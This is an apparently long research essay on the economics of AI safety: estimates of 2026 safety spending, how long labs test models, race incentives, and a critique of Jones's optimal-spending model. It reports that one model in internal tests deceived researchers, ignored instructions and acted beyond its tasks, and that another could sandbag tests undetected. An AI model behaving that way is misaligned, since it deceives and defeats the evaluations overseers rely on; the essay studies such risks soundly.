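Among government institutes whose budgets are easy to find, Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded, with £66 million (roughly $90 million) per financial year. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how to control them. It also has priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is a lump sum, so it can't be added to the yearly £66 million.

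The same package contains £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence. This money could lower the risk of serious harm from AI, since detecting an outbreak early helps whether or not AI contributed to it. Counting it as AI safety spending would more than triple the amount announced in October. The calculation below excludes it because most of it would be useful even without dangerous AI.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. The administration asked Congress to raise this to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Congress had not settled the budget by November, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the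 Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Even the $11 million partly pays for work other than safety, since the center's focus areas include spreading American AI through the economy and tracking competition with China (NIST 2026). But NIST also does related work outside the center. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement for fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI. NIST therefore probably spends between $11 million and $55 million on AI safety.

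Labs pay for some of the government work. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million. If some of OpenAI's money goes to a university, it could be counted three times, in OpenAI's safety spending, the institute's grants and the university's research income. The new British biosecurity laboratory will get up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These could be counted twice, as a donation by the labs and as part of the government's programme.

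### A range for the whole world

The estimate below counts only money, for 2026, because adding papers, people and money together would count most of the work three times. For example, a researcher at a non-profit who publishes at ICLR on a grant from Coefficient Giving would appear in all three counts.

| Source of spending | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | Low: roughly Anthropic's safety compute and nothing else. High: three labs each spend $1.4 billion on safety compute, plus $0.8 billion for staff |
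| Groups funded by philanthropy | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Low: they spend what donors gave in 2025. High: they spend most of the 2026 money within the year |
| Government institutes | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | Low: the British institute and CAISI. High: adds a third of the new British money, the rest of NIST's AI work and $100 million for all other countries |
| Other research, mostly at universities | $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion | 1,250 papers a year at $100,000 to $500,000 each |
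| Total | $1.2 billion | $7.4 billion | |

The lab row is based on the rough conversion of Anthropic's 6 percent into dollars. That conversion gave $650 million a year for the first half of 2026, and the low figure is a little under that. The high figure applies the same 3.6 percent of compute and infrastructure spending to Anthropic's third quarter, when it spent nearly $10 billion, and assumes that two other labs match Anthropic. No published figure supports the assumption about the other labs. Both figures use Anthropic's narrow definition of safety work, and counting mixed projects and misuse filters could make them several times larger.

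The university row includes only papers without a visible link to a safety organisation or funder, to avoid counting philanthropic money twice. The cost per paper is a guess. The low figure is about what a doctoral student costs for a year, and the high one allows for senior staff and a lot of compute. The row leaves out research that the three conferences rejected or that was never submitted to them.

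Worldwide spending on AI safety in 2026 was therefore probably between $1 billion and $10 billion, of which roughly $0.7 billion to $2.4 billion was outside the labs. Nearly three quarters of the difference between the low and high totals comes from uncertainty about the labs' spending, so publishing OpenAI's or Google's safety budget would narrow the range more than perfect records from every charity and government.

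## How long do labs test models, and how long should they?

These spending totals exclude the time labs take to test finished models before release, which costs them sales and delays the benefits to users.

### What the public record shows

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, some at OpenAI and some at outside groups that test its models, said they had just days for evaluations that would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

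OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. A shorter test isn't always a weaker one, because a computer can run overnight what took a team of people weeks in 2023. But the testers said they had run out of time, and they were in a position to know. Some of them had also spent part of their time on earlier versions of a model than the one OpenAI released.

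METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported having about three weeks, rather than days, with OpenAI's o3 model before its release that same month. The record for 2026 consists mostly of release dates and includes little about when testing began.

GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI discussed its concerns publicly. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. It promised more testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at least 27 days after the first worrying results, though it may have spent some of that time on further training or on building safeguards.

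Labs publish reports called system cards with their new models, and these tend to give test results but not dates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published alongside the system card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on most safety tests. It describes attempts by people and by AI to get around the model's safeguards, and a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It does not give the date testing started, the number of days it took or the time outside testers had.

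A few weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

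This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a commercially important model. It is weaker evidence that the tests are long enough, since a short test can catch a model that misbehaves often and still miss one that misbehaves rarely. Stopping the model also delayed customers by only perhaps two to six weeks, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI's release schedule doesn't show how long it tests its models either. It released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models within one month and planned GPT-6.1 for the next. These short gaps don't necessarily mean rushed testing, because a lab that works on several models at once could test each for three months and still release one every month.

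### Thirty days for the government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which labs give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that a wider release usually comes after the partners get access, so the public may wait longer.

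The 30-day period came out of bargaining. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, a Trump ally who had by then left the White House, with securing the shorter period. Neither account suggests that anyone estimated how much risk the extra 60 days would have removed.

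It is also hard to tell how the scheme works in practice, because the administration finished the details in August but had not published them by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models the scheme covered was unclear.

### When a planner would stop testing

A planner would test a model until another week of testing reduces the expected damage by less than the delay costs society. Suppose a model could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and the first week of testing lowers the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.025. Those weeks reduce the expected damage by $1 billion, $500 million and $250 million. If each week of delay costs society $300 million, the planner tests for two weeks and then releases the model.

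If a lab delays a model's release by a week, users lose only that week's benefit from its improvements over the previous model, which they can keep using.

Now suppose the lab would bear 5 percent of the harm and receives a third of the benefit, so that a week's delay costs it $100 million. The first week of testing is worth only $50 million to the lab, so it releases the model at once. If it would instead bear a third of the harm, it would value the three weeks of testing at $333 million, $167 million and $83 million, and would test for two weeks, as the planner would. The two errors cancel because the lab ignores two thirds of the harm and also two thirds of what its users lose by waiting.

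Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, prove a general version of this result. In their model a lab can release now or wait one period and test. If it releases an unsafe model, the harm happens straight away, and the lab then withdraws the model. If it waits, the test catches an unsafe model with probability β and never raises a false alarm. When both periods count equally and testing is worthwhile at all, the planner releases now only if

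(1 − λ) × S > λ × β × D

Here λ is the chance the model is unsafe, S is what a safe model is worth to society in one period, and D is the harm an unsafe one does. The left side is the expected benefit lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected harm the test would prevent. The lab follows the same rule with its own profit in place of S and its liability in place of D.

The table applies these rules to a case where a disaster costs $1 trillion, a safe model is worth $4 billion per period, and a test catches 80 percent of unsafe models. As before, the lab receives a third of the benefit and bears 5 percent of the harm.

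| Chance that the model is unsafe | What the planner does | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Releases now | Releases now |
| 1% | Tests first | Releases now |
| 3% | Never releases | Releases now |
| 5% | Never releases | Tests first |
| 15% | Never releases | Never releases |

At 3 percent, the lab immediately releases an AI model that the planner would not release even if it passed the test. Saying the planner would never release it is a little too strong, because the economic model has only two periods. If society could enjoy a safe AI model for years afterwards, or if the lab could repair an unsafe one, the planner would be more willing to test it before deciding.

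The quality of the test matters as much as its length. If the test catches fewer than half of unsafe models, nobody in this example should wait for it. They should either release immediately or not at all, and at a 1 percent chance of disaster, the planner would not release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. But if a model deliberately did badly on tests unprompted, extra weeks of the same tests would add very little.

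### Why labs release too early

When two labs compete, each also has to consider the other. Choi and colleagues assume that whoever releases first keeps more than half of the market later. The leader learns from its users' data, can use its best model to build the next one, and has customers who find switching inconvenient.

Suppose a safe model earns $1 billion per period for a lab with the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it $1 billion, and a model has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. That is a much higher risk of disaster than any lab would accept, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Any lab that waits can use a perfect test. Releasing without the test loses $100 million on average, so two labs deciding jointly would both wait.

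But a lab that releases a safe model first keeps 80 percent of the market rather than 50 percent. The extra 30 percent is worth $300 million if the rival's model is also safe, since otherwise the lab has no competitor.

If the two models have unrelated flaws, both are safe about 20 percent of the time and the head start is worth $61 million on average. This is less than the $100 million loss, so neither lab wants to release early alone. But if both release, they share the market and therefore the loss, at $50 million each. The head start is then worth more than each lab's loss, so both may release early because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out.

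If the two models share all their flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time and the head start is worth $135 million. Each lab then releases early, whatever it expects the other to do. Similarity makes the rush worse because being first pays when both models are safe, and similar models are more often safe together. The leading labs use similar methods and data, so this result may be relevant to them.

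A lab can still choose to slow down, even if that means falling behind its competitors. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Why labs may also wait too long

When tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect, because a lab can learn from a rival's release whether its own model is safe. In an example with the same profits and losses, the models share all their flaws and have a 62 percent chance of being unsafe, the test catches only 70 percent of unsafe models, and the first lab to release keeps 60 percent of the market. If one lab releases early alone, it loses $12 million on average, while the lab that waits earns $152 million. So both wait and earn $32 million each, although they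 would have earned $70 million each if both had released early and learned whether their models were safe.

Excessive waiting isn't much of a worry when the risk is a catastrophe. The labs have waited too long only in terms of their own profits, and Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when neither lab releases early. Excessive waiting is a more serious concern for everyday errors, where the harm is modest and a lab can fix the errors afterwards.

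Their model also takes the quality of the test and the chance of a flaw as given. A real lab can make its tests better and flaws less likely by spending more on safety, and the paper leaves open whether competition makes labs spend more or less.

### Learning by waiting or by using

The case for a long test also depends on how people learn about dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that many industries could adopt and whose risks society learns about over time. If a disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up, so it is best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can justify slower adoption, because a more powerful technology may do more damage.

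Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI. Under that assumption, waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it once it finds a problem.

Each argument seems right for a different kind of risk. No lab could have predicted every way students would misuse chatbots, and a lab can correct such problems with an update. But testers can study a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon before release, and nobody can undo the deaths such a weapon would cause. Releasing a model to a small group first is a sensible compromise, because the lab learns from real use while fewer people can do harm with the model.

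Some releases are also harder to reverse than others. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the company could not take back the weights once they were released (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). A planner would test such a model for longer than one that runs only on the lab's own computers.

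### The missing number of weeks

There seems to be no published estimate of the best testing time in weeks. Choi and colleagues divide time into two periods of unspecified length, so a planner can use their results to decide whether to test, but not how many weeks to test for.

An estimate would need a record of when testers found each serious problem. If they found twelve in the first week, six in the second and three in the third, they could expect one or two in the fourth. Software engineers have used this kind of projection for decades to decide when to stop looking for ordinary bugs. The labs presumably have the dates in their logs, along with the problems discovered only after release.

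The curve may be less smooth for dangerous abilities. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a secondhand account, says testers took two months to uncover some of the threats from GPT-4. If that is right, a team that stopped finding new problems after three weeks could have ended its testing too soon.

The planner would also need to know how much more the new model is worth per week than the old one, which a lab could estimate from sales and from what customers say they would pay. The hardest number to get is the chance that a problem the testers missed leads to a disaster. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, changing the estimate of how much risk another week of testing removes by 0.03 percentage points changes the value of that week by $300 million, the full cost of a week's delay in the example.

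## How much of its income should society spend to reduce the risk?

Charles Jones calculated how much of its income the United States should spend each year to make human extinction from AI less likely. In his main case, the answer is 15.8 percent of GDP, or nearly $5 trillion a year. That is about 500 times the highest plausible figure for what the whole world spends on AI safety now.

### From Covid-19 to AI

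Jones starts by comparing AI risk to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans responded to the pandemic by staying home and closing businesses, which cost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice to reduce it might be worthwhile.

He puts little weight on this comparison and says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and found that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, neither of which is true of extinction from AI.

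In the simple calculation behind the paper, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. But this is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. The paper uses a model to work out what they should actually spend, which depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

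### The planner's rule as an equation

In the model, one person stands for the whole of society. This person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Humanity then goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises, or it survives and the danger is over. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

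u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, V is the satisfaction from the rest of life after the period, and β is a discount factor, because people care somewhat less about the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in extinction risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If we multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c, we get the rule in the form Jones uses:

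s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The mitigation share, s, is the fraction of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is mitigation spending relative to consumption. The elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Finally, v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so valuing a remaining life at $10 million makes v about 180.

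Jones then puts in numbers that he considers low. He takes a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In dollars this is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 a person, as Lashkari shows. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same, but $1,000 is 1.8 percent of actual consumption and about 1.2 percent of actual GDP.

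In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8 percent was "likely optimal." By March this had become "could be optimal." The calculation supports little more than this weaker claim, because the elasticity of 0.01 is a guess and can't be constant. If society spends almost nothing on the problem, spending 1 percent more will hardly change the risk.

### How much risk the money removes

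To get beyond this rough sum, Jones needs a formula for how the risk responds to spending. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, which is 1 percent in the baseline. Spending could remove at most a share φ of that risk, and he sets φ at one half. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α controls how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Since α is hard to picture, he derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, which he also sets at one half. For a period of T years, αN equals −T × ln(1 − ξ), or about 6.9 when T is ten.

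So spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of that half. Spending one year's GDP lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625 percent.

The model also assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people when they consume half as much, so large sacrifices hurt disproportionately. It lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 times a year's consumption for two reasons. A typical 40-year-old American has 40 years left now but would have only 30 left when the risk arrives, and the model discounts those years by 1 percent a year.

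With these inputs, the best amount to spend on mitigation is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Spending this much removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction. The result is much higher than 1.8 percent because the elasticity at that level of spending is 0.275, more than 27 times the value used in the rough calculation.

| Change from the baseline | Best mitigation share (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
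|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
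| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The best share of income to spend can fall when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, society can remove most of that risk for less, and the best share falls to 12.5 percent. The last row adds a future population as large as today's and counts each future life as worth twice the remaining life of an average American now. All the other rows count only people already alive.

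Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. For each one, he drew five inputs uniformly at random: the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the number of years from 5 to 20. He repeated the simulations with future people included, and with risks of up to 10 percent.

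| Simulations | Average best share | Runs with a best share of at least 1% | Runs with a best share of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Future people count | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk between 0 and 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the main version of the model, optimal spending falls between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of runs. In the rest, it is either zero or more than 1 percent, which would be a huge programme.

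### When the best amount is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth. In the model this happens when u′(y), the satisfaction lost with the first dollar, is larger than −δ′(0) × β × V. At zero spending the slope of the risk formula is αN × φ × δ₀, so the best amount is zero when

αN × φ × δ₀ × (value of life in years of consumption) < 1

Jones simplifies this by replacing αN with ξ × T. The other terms together are the willingness to pay, meaning what people would give to get rid of all the removable risk. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. The rule becomes

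ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, or about 4.2 without the simplification, so spending is worthwhile. Cutting any one input fivefold reverses this. If money could remove only 10 percent of the risk, or if a year's GDP eliminated only 10 percent of the removable part, the product would be about 0.6. With a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3. None of these values is absurd, and the simulations include many like them, which is why a third of the runs have zero spending.

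### Ten years of costs and one year of income

The same arithmetic shows a problem with the model itself. In the baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 each at $85,000 a year. In return, their risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so they pay four times what the reduction is worth. Willingness to pay leads to the same contradiction. People would pay 60 percent of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, but in the model they pay 158 percent of a year's GDP to eliminate two thirds of it.

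The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula for the risk counts ten years of spending, but the rule for the best share of income to spend compares the value of life with a single year's consumption. Giving up 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs ten times as much as giving it up for one, and the model leaves out this extra cost. Neither Lashkari's slides nor the published comment on the paper mentions this, but anyone can check it with Jones's figures.

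The correction is to compare the value of life with ten years of consumption, which divides the product in the zero-spending rule by ten, from 4.2 to 0.42. The first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best share in the baseline is zero. It is also zero in all the other selfish cases in the table, although the case where a year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk narrowly misses the threshold. If future people count, the best share falls from 29.5 percent to about 5 percent. A rough recalculation of the simulations gives zero spending in about 85 percent of runs in the main version, and in about half when the risk can be as high as 10 percent.

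This means that spending on AI safety is justified only if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than the baseline assumes. With a risk of 5 percent, the median answer to one version of the question in a large survey of AI researchers, the corrected formula gives about 8 percent of GDP a year, and with a risk of 10 percent it gives 15.8 percent again. If the risk stays at 1 percent but the first dollars reduce it ten times as fast, the best share is about 2 percent.

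A modest programme is also easier to justify than the baseline. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. Spending that much every year for ten years would cost the United States $1 trillion. If the lives of its 340 million people are valued at $10 million each, the money is well spent if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Under the baseline assumptions, the programme would achieve a little over a third of that reduction. But those assumptions include no cheap early gains. It seems likely, in a field this small, that some of the most useful safety work costs only a few billion dollars. If so, the first part of the programme would do much better.

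The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is a chapter in a book on the economics of AI. Its abstract refers to risks over the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade, as in the working paper, but it still concludes that spending should be at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most cases. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by the book's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, still gives a baseline of around 16 percent. Writing for Stanford's business school in January, Gilson (2026) quoted Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." He is probably right, since current spending is so low, but the model supports this claim less strongly than the headline figures suggest.

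### Is extinction worth the sum of the deaths?

Economists usually measure the value of a statistical life using risks of around 1 in 10,000 per year, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. A 1 percent risk is about 100 times larger, so the same value may not apply. Jones partly addresses this because in his model each additional dollar spent hurts more than the last, which the simple calculation ignores. But he still starts from a value measured using small risks.

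An older dispute concerned the opposite problem, a catastrophe far less likely than the risks economists usually study. In a 2004 book, the American judge Richard Posner considered the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. He valued each life at only $50,000, because what people will pay to avoid a risk is not proportional to its probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article by Eric Johnson, objected that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end, and returned to a standard $5 million. Johnson seems right about what a planner should do, since otherwise a government could place a lower value on the same lives by dividing one large risk into many tiny ones. Posner may still be right about how people behave. Either way, his reason for using a low figure doesn't apply to a risk of 1 percent.

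Another objection is that extinction may not be equivalent to 8 billion separate deaths. Lashkari raises this as an open question, and the difference could justify either more spending or less. Extinction could be worse than the sum of the deaths because it would also take the children, friends and unfinished work that usually remain when one person dies. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses this difference to explain why people might pay less for prevention. Parents who care about their children have a reason to invest for a time after their own death. The prospect of extinction removes that reason, which makes people more impatient and less willing to pay. But this result describes people's incentives, and a social planner wouldn't have to share their impatience.

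Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on the chapter, looks for evidence in what governments already spend on another threat to the whole planet. By her estimate, the United States will have spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids between 2015 and 2025, including a mission that successfully changed an asteroid's path in 2022. She puts the chance of a strike that would kill all or much of the American population at about 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 lives on average:

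340 million × 0.0000012 × 10 ≈ 4,080

Dividing $3 billion by 4,080 gives roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait. With a value that low, the best mitigation share in his baseline would be zero even without correcting the units.

The asteroid figure is weak evidence of what people think their lives are worth. A country that buys protection at $0.75 million a life shows only that it values lives at that much or more. We could conclude that it values them at no more than that if it had turned down further protection at the same price. Chevalier in effect assumes it did, by supposing that each dollar does as much good as the last, and she acknowledges that other assumptions would raise the figure. Her reading has some support, because in 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the larger nearby asteroids by 2020 and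 then left the project mostly unfunded for years. But voters don't seem to have wanted that. In a 2023 poll that she cites, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. So the low spending may be a political failure, in which case it is evidence of what governments are likely to do about AI, not of what they should do.

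The value of a statistical life also leaves out disasters in which nobody dies. Lashkari asks about mass unemployment, extreme concentration of power, and the loss of the meaning people find in work. A full account would have to value these separately. They would strengthen the case for spending if the same safety effort prevents them.

### The assumed risk and effectiveness

The 65.1 percent in the simulations is the share of assumed input combinations for which the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP, not the probability that it should. Different input ranges would give a different share.

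The range for the risk, 0 to 2 percent, looks conservative compared with surveys of AI researchers, though Lashkari warns that such surveys have biases. Some economists think the danger is smaller or of a different kind. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that people have no reason to threaten an AI that is economically valuable to them, so the AI wouldn't need to kill them in self-defence. These arguments cover only part of the risk, since Jones also counts malicious use, such as making a deadly virus with AI, which Gans agrees deserves more attention.

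Lashkari suggests that a planner who doesn't trust any single estimate might prepare for the worst one in the range. With a risk of 2 percent, the original model gives a best share of 23.2 percent. But the same caution can rule out spending if the planner is equally pessimistic about effectiveness and the worst possibility is that the money achieves nothing.

The assumption about effectiveness is the hardest one to defend, because nothing in the paper ties it to actual safety work. Under the baseline, cutting the risk by the first 0.1 percentage points costs about $10 trillion, or a third of a year's American GDP. Shulman and Thornley assume that measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would achieve a cut of that size for less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI, which is at least 25 times cheaper. They count disasters that would kill at least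 5 billion people, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value of $7 million a life and a steep discount rate of 7 percent a year, those lives are worth $646 billion, more than the measures cost.

But their estimate of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgment. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. So two careful cost-benefit analyses differ by a factor of 25 or more on how much safety costs, and neither has data to show which is right.

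It is also unclear what the money would buy. According to Lashkari, all investment in AI was about 1 percent of American GDP when he discussed the paper, so a mitigation share of 15.8 percent would have been roughly 16 times that investment. Safety groups already report a shortage of people to hire, so spending on this scale would have to mean something other than research, most likely developing AI more slowly. Gans says that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI. If so, most of the cost would be lost benefits from AI. The model leaves these out because it assumes that income stays the same whatever society does about safety.

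The model also allows only one decision, made before anyone learns more. In practice a government could start with a small programme, find out how much risk it removes, and expand it if the results are good. Lashkari recommends a version in which information arrives over time. In that version, some early spending would probably be worthwhile even where the one-off calculation gives zero, because it would show how effective safety work is.

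### One country as the payer

The person in the model pays for safety and gets all the benefit. Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending, and that national governments are the natural candidates. A government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but one that prevents human extinction also protects every other country and has no way to charge them for it.

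How much this matters depends on whose GDP the effectiveness figures describe. They may describe American GDP, which is about a quarter of the world's. If so, and if people everywhere value their lives in proportion to their incomes, the first dollar spent is worth 42 cents to Americans and about $1.70 to the world, after the correction for units. Chevalier reports that this proportionality roughly holds for Europe, where GDP per person and the estimated value of a life are both about half the American level. An American government that counted only its own citizens would then spend nothing, while a planner for the whole world would spend about 1.8 percent of world GDP a year. If the figures instead describe world GDP, the first dollar is worth 42 cents to the world and only about 10 cents to the United States.

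Countries can close some of this gap by sharing the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the United States would not pay for it alone, but a group of countries that split the cost would.

Asteroid defence suggests that countries can share the cost of reducing a risk, but only to a limited extent. The European Space Agency spent about $400 million on its own mission to study the asteroid that NASA had deflected. But Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and that the rest of the world spends almost nothing. She expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because AI also brings large and immediate profits. If the United States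 restrained its labs, other countries might develop AI faster in response, which would undo some of the reduction in risk.

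## Do other economic models agree that spending is too low?

Jones concluded that the United States should in most cases spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk, although his baseline gives zero once we correct its units. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different models, but some of these models share his assumptions or borrow from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

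### A gamble on very fast growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study a planner deciding whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable job better than people. They assume that such AI makes the economy grow explosively only if it also takes over the important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow growth down. Society therefore has to choose between slow growth and fast growth that carries the risk of giving AI control over those decisions.

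The chance of disaster depends on four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that an AI with good goals can't be corrected when they later go wrong (p₄). The total is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each of the four is 50 percent likely, this comes to about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk the planner would accept and how much the planner would pay to avoid it, without claiming to know the true probabilities.

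In the main case, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and by 30 percent a year under a well-behaved AI, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. If the only risk of extinction is at the moment of takeover, the planner goes ahead with the takeover only if that risk is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner goes ahead only if it is at least 196 years away. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never goes ahead.

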